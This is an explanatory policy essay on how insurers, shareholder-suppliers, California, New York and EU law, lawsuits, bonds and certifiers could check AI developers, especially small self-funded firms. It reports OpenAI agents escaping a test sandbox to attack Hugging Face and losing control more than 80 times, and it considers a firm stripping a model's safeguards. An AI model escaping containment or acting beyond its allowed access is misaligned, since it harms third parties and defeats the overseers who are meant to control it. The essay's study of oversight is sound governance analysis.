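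The insurer's incentive to check is also limited. It loses nothing from harm above the $500 million, or from an attack that nobody can trace to the model, since liability insurance pays only when the policyholder would otherwise have to. Policies also usually last a year, so a developer could buy cover in January and train the dangerous model in June. The policy would have to require the developer to report the new model before launching it.

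### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that would rule out almost any claim connected with AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time.

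Other insurers saw a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling companies cover, through Lloyd's of London, against AI tools performing worse than expected. Armilla tests each tool first and declines to cover those it considers too likely to fail. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla tested it and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

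These policies come closest to replacing an investor's due diligence, because someone with money at stake tests the product. But they mostly insure ordinary businesses against mistakes by the AI they use, and few would pay for a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.015% of the $2 trillion in outside damage in the early-release example.

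### Why rare, vast losses are hard to insure

Insurance works best when losses are common and unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. The insurer should expect 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims

so the total will almost always be below $130 million. The insurer can charge each firm a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve.

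Now suppose all 10,000 firms rent the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw hits all of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, so it needs access to that much capital. If keeping it available costs 8% a year, the insurer has to charge about $800 million on top of the expected claims. Each firm's premium rises from about $10,000 to about $90,000, and many firms would go without insurance.

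A large insurer could do better than this by using the same capital to back other risks, such as earthquakes, that are unlikely to strike in the same year. It could also pass some of the risk to other insurers. But both methods work only if someone can estimate the risk. Insurers have decades of records on house fires but none on AI catastrophes, and each new model may differ from the last. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, premiums based on their estimates would differ a hundredfold.

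Insurers seem better suited to frequent, traceable failures, which investors already have some reason to prevent. Governments have made insurance compulsory for some dangerous industries, but a private insurer can't make an AI firm buy a policy.

### Suppliers that also own shares

A large developer also depends on suppliers much more than a small firm does. Anthropic couldn't train or run its models without chips and data centres from companies such as Google, Amazon and Broadcom. Any of them could slow it down, but all three own part of it.

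*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a $26 billion private sale of shares to seven companies alongside the stock market listing. Five of the buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, which also offers to lend Anthropic money for its rent, bought about $1 billion of stock. After the sale, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6%. Amazon's stake is above the 12% limit that Rijo reported, so the limit may not count all its shares.

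At the closing price on November 20, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.6 trillion and Google's stake about $215 billion. If Google refused to supply computing power for a dangerous model and Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Google would lose about $21 billion on its shares, in addition to the payments for the computing power. An independent supplier would lose only the payments. Broadcom has another reason to keep Anthropic growing, because a developer that delays its products may find it harder to repay a loan.

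Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a cloud company and a developer have close financial ties. If Google had to tell a regulator about a suspicious training run at Anthropic, it would be reporting a company it partly owns. The problem is worst when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does for its own models, because then there is no separate supplier. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on the closest partnerships.

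Owning shares could also make a supplier more careful, though mainly about dangers that could lower Anthropic's value. Because Google competes with Anthropic, if Google refused service on safety grounds, Anthropic could reasonably suspect it of trying to help its own Gemini models, and competition regulators might too.

The new shares that suppliers bought have no vote on general matters, so suppliers would have to apply any pressure through their contracts. These govern when Anthropic can draw money, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that a supplier has used them to ask for a safer release either.

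### A firm that needs almost no suppliers

The three founders who stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model have no model provider to watch them, and their model is only months behind the best closed ones. If they rent machines, the cloud company knows how much computing power they use, but generally not what they use it for. If they buy their own machines, no cloud company knows even how much they use. A server with eight advanced chips can cost $300,000 or more, which is a lot for three people but less than many small businesses borrow to open. The founders can also do without insurance and take payment in cryptocurrency.

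Avoiding every supplier is inconvenient, and a firm that wants ordinary customers will still need card payments and probably an app store. Suppliers therefore have the most influence over firms that want to look respectable. Medvi, for example, might have changed its advertising quickly if card companies had threatened to drop it, but a group planning to attack hospitals and demand a ransom would not need a card company.

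Even that group needs chips, and a chip could in principle check the work it is doing and block a malicious model, whoever owns the machine. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this idea but rejects it as a general solution, because it would put a government-mandated security vulnerability into all frontier AI hardware and might let the government watch everything people do with that hardware.

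## Can the law do the checking when there are no investors?

A government can regulate a firm that has no investors, insurance or cloud provider. But the main laws on frontier AI are aimed mostly at large developers, and a small self-funded firm can avoid nearly all of the duties those laws impose.

### What do California and New York require?

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

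Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The law's fines apply only to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

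No developer needs the state's permission to release a model. A large developer could publish a summary of its hospital-hacking tests and release the model the same day. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI didn't have to report its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

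New York's RAISE Act will be similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Large private developers will also have to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, so a regulator will see part of their cap tables. The Act doesn't require this of smaller developers.

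The amendments weakened the act in other ways. They cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the original act also covered some distilled models, which are small models trained with the help of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation is a cheap way for a small firm to get close to the frontier, but most small firms would have been exempt anyway, because the original act counted a developer as large only if it had spent over $100 million on computing power for training.

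### How does the EU treat a firm that modifies a model?

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for its strictest duties on models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of business users. A provider of any size that offers such a model in the EU must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

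A firm that small could conceivably reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If 10²⁶ operations take 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, 10²⁵ take about 13 million chip-hours, which would cost about $26 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Few small firms train a model from scratch, though, when they can modify someone else's. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that does this generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold covers retraining that takes a lot of computing power, but not changes that take little and can be just as dangerous. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that people can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards with very little computing power.

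The AI Act also has rules for particular uses of AI, which apply to firms of any size. It bans some practices, such as manipulating people into seriously harmful decisions. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or keeping a power grid safe. Those requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

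### One small firm under all three laws

A hypothetical firm has five people, $40 million in revenue and no investors. It downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and spends $1 million on further training to make the model better at finding security flaws and stop it from refusing risky requests. The firm sells subscriptions to an AI agent that tests companies' networks, but a customer could also use it to attack a hospital's network.

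At $2 per chip-hour, the extra training takes about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 0.2% of the original total. To exceed the EU's one-third threshold, the firm would have to spend about $170 million, more than four times its revenue.

Under California's definitions, this firm is probably not a frontier developer. Its version seems to count as a frontier model, because the total computing power for a modified model includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the firm used only a tiny part of it. New York's wording is the same.

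| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: publish basic facts, report incidents | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations | Probably not |
| California and New York: publish a safety plan and risk assessments, or face fines | Those developers, if revenue was also above $500 million | No |
| EU: test the model and reduce systemic risks | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, including firms whose modification passes the one-third threshold | No |
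| EU: duties for high-risk uses | Firms whose systems do things like screen job applicants | Not for this product |
| EU: avoid banned practices, tell people when they are dealing with an AI | Firms of any size | Yes, if it sells in the EU |

If a court did treat the firm as a frontier developer, the firm would have only the basic duties and face no fines under either state's law. The EU could fine it for a banned practice, but the maximum for a business this small is 7% of revenue, or $2.8 million.

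The developer of the original model may have had to assess it before publishing it. But none of the three laws clearly requires anyone to test the version without safeguards.

### Should rules apply to the company, the model or the use?

Dean Ball, the policy researcher who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers rules for companies to rules for models. He argues that developers change their models almost weekly, while the company stays the same. A rule for the company can also cover its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. The July attack supports this argument, because it happened during internal testing, where a rule about releases wouldn't have applied. There are also few frontier developers, so a regulator could get to know them well.

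Rules for models have the advantage of targeting the source of the danger. A model that can break into hospital networks is equally dangerous whether its developer has five employees or five thousand. Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a regulator could step in early.

But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse over time. Ball estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, the same ability takes a fifth as much computing power each year, so a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary new models will pass thresholds meant for the frontier, so a fixed number can end up covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this,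 but someone would have to test the model to see whether the rule applied.

Rules on how AI is used can cover every firm, including one that trains no models, without restricting harmless products. Regulators who already understand medicine or banking can enforce them. But breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, and a rule about AI won't deter the people who do it. To help the hospital, the rule would have to apply to the firm that sells the agent, for example by requiring anyone selling an automated hacking tool to check that customers have permission to test a network. That would cover the five-person firm, but only if lawmakers had thought of this use in advance.

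### Why spare small firms?

Paperwork takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If complying with a safety law costs $2 million a year, that would be 5% of the five-person firm's revenue but about 0.01% of what Anthropic earned in a single quarter. Rules that only big companies can afford to follow could also protect those companies from competitors.

Small firms are usually behind the frontier, so large developers will normally encounter a dangerous ability first. Ball describes regulating the frontier as a way for governments to preview what many more people will soon be able to do. If a large developer reports that its model can break into hospital networks, hospitals have some time to fix them before small firms can offer models that do the same.

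This argument depends on how much time there is to prepare. Open-weight models seem to be only four to ten months behind the best closed ones, and a hospital may need longer than that to replace old equipment. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But it has to keep the definitions focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier, so the updates may not cover small firms.

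Congress has considered a similar approach. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would vary developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft from two of its sponsors would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In mid-November a comprehensive federal bill had still not passed, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

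Lawmakers could also exempt small firms from the expensive duties only. Reporting a serious incident costs little, and a five-person firm could do it as easily as a large developer.

### Can victims sue a firm that has little money?

Victims can sue a firm of any size that harms them. In the United States, they usually have to show that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. The main advantage of this system is that no regulator has to foresee the danger. The firm knows its product best, and it has a reason to look for problems because it may have to pay for the damage.

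The hospital's patients would find it hard to win their case, though. They would need to prove that the attackers used this firm's agent and that a careful firm would have kept the safeguards. The firm could argue that the attackers would have used another model if its agent had been unavailable.

Even if the patients won, they might get very little. If the firm has $12 million and the court awards $600 million, they would receive two cents for every dollar awarded. This is the judgment-proof problem again. The founders can make it worse by paying themselves the profits each year, as long as the company can still pay its debts.

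Limited liability doesn't protect people from being sued for their own carelessness, however. If one of the founders personally removed the safeguards, the patients could sue that founder as well as the company. In a firm of five, the owners are likely to have done such things themselves, so they have more to fear than shareholders in a large company. But their houses and savings would cover only a small fraction of the $600 million.

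### Compulsory insurance or a bond

A law could require firms that sell powerful AI agents to carry, say, $100 million of liability insurance. If the insurer thought there was a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount, it would charge the five-person firm at least $1 million, or 2.5% of its revenue. If keeping the safeguards cut that chance to 0.2%, the firm could save about $800,000 a year. The firm would then have a reason to take care even though it has little to lose in court.

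American nuclear plants already work under a rule like this. Each site must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a shared fund.

A firm could instead post a bond, either by depositing money or by paying a guarantor to promise that victims will be paid. Unlike an insurer, a guarantor can reclaim what it paid from the firm, so the firm has more reason to be careful. But a guarantor would probably want collateral, and a firm with $40 million in revenue may not have anything close to $100 million to offer.

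Both remedies give private companies the power to decide who can do business. Insurers struggle to price AI catastrophes even when customers want the cover, and if they refused to sell it, a law requiring it would shut firms down. Some people would welcome that for a firm whose agent can attack hospitals, but the law could also close useful firms whose risks are merely unfamiliar.

A founder who ignores safety rules may also ignore a rule requiring insurance, unless a cloud company or payment firm asks for proof of cover.

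### What can a state do afterwards?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

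OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also said it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

The investigation has already produced information that investors and the public might never have received. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all these incidents. Even a state that can issue subpoenas can therefore struggle to find out what happened. Alabama issued its own subpoena in August, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

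California could use the same general laws against the five-person firm, because those laws have no $500 million threshold that would exempt it. They matter here because a self-funded firm has usually promised the attorneys general nothing, whereas OpenAI made special promises to them when it restructured. A court could order the firm to stop selling its agent and could punish the founders if they disobeyed.

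But the state first has to notice the firm. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and OpenAI then announced that its models were responsible. A small firm whose customer attacked a hospital might never find out, or might keep quiet. California also took four months to sue OpenAI, one of the most closely watched companies in the world. If the small firm had published its modified model, people could have copied it during a delay that long, and no court order could get the copies back.

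### Could private bodies certify developers?

Ball proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. A developer that joined would submit to oversight by one of these bodies and have to show more care than the law normally requires. In return, victims couldn't sue it under ordinary injury law when a customer misused its models.

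Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with AI. He wants the private bodies to compete over cost, technical standards and methods of checking to find out which approach works. A developer that disliked all of them could stay out and risk lawsuits.

But the reward would mean little to the firms with the least to lose. Suppose a large developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $20 billion claim over misuse, so protection is worth an average of $400 million a year. The five-person firm with $12 million faces the same 2% chance, but it can't pay more than it owns, so protection is worth only $240,000 a year. If certification costs $500,000, the firm won't get certified. The system would leave this gap because Ball designed it for frontier developers and doesn't expect it to control everyone else.

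Victims would also lose the right to sue a certified developer when others misuse its model. If the model helped attackers break into a hospital, for example, the patients would have to pursue the attackers, who may be anonymous or abroad. The public gains from this bargain only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

California lawmakers considered a similar plan in 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. It would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits, but it didn't pass that year. Legislators have also considered requiring outside audits without offering legal protection in return. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only makes large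 developers describe how they use outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits.

The main objection to Ball's plan is that certifiers would compete for clients. If one fails three developers in ten and another fails one in twenty, a developer with something to hide will choose the lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for good credit ratings on risky mortgage investments. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and a government could withdraw its approval from a lax certifier. But to find out that a certifier was lax, the government would have to check some of the developers itself.

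Letting someone other than the developer choose the certifier may work better. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some randomly selected factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI certifiers could work the same way, but developers would lose the free choice that makes Ball's certifiers compete. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about what a new model might do.

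### Who would blow the whistle in a firm of two?

SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report dangers. A frontier developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, as long as they reasonably believe this. It also can't make them sign contracts that forbid such reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

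Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. They must tell the employee every month what they are doing about the concern, and share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. In the hospital-hacking case, this could get the test results to the board even though the chief executive was withholding them, but a quarterly report could easily arrive after a launch three weeks away.

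The protection has gaps even at a large company. This part of the law covers only employees responsible for safety risks, so it doesn't protect a salesperson who overhears the test results. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal, so that law may not protect someone who reports it. The amended RAISE Act has no similar whistleblower chapter.

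These rules hardly help in a firm of two founders. The firm probably isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 doesn't apply. Neither founder has a boss who might fire them, and neither could report the other anonymously, because the other would know who did it. A founder keeps quiet for fear of losing the business. If each founder makes $5 million a year from the agent, a law against retaliation wouldn't replace that income.

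Outsiders are more likely to report such a firm. Under both states' laws, any member of the public, including a contractor, a customer or the hospital itself, can report a critical safety incident. But the incident has to involve a frontier model, and in most cases someone must already have been hurt.
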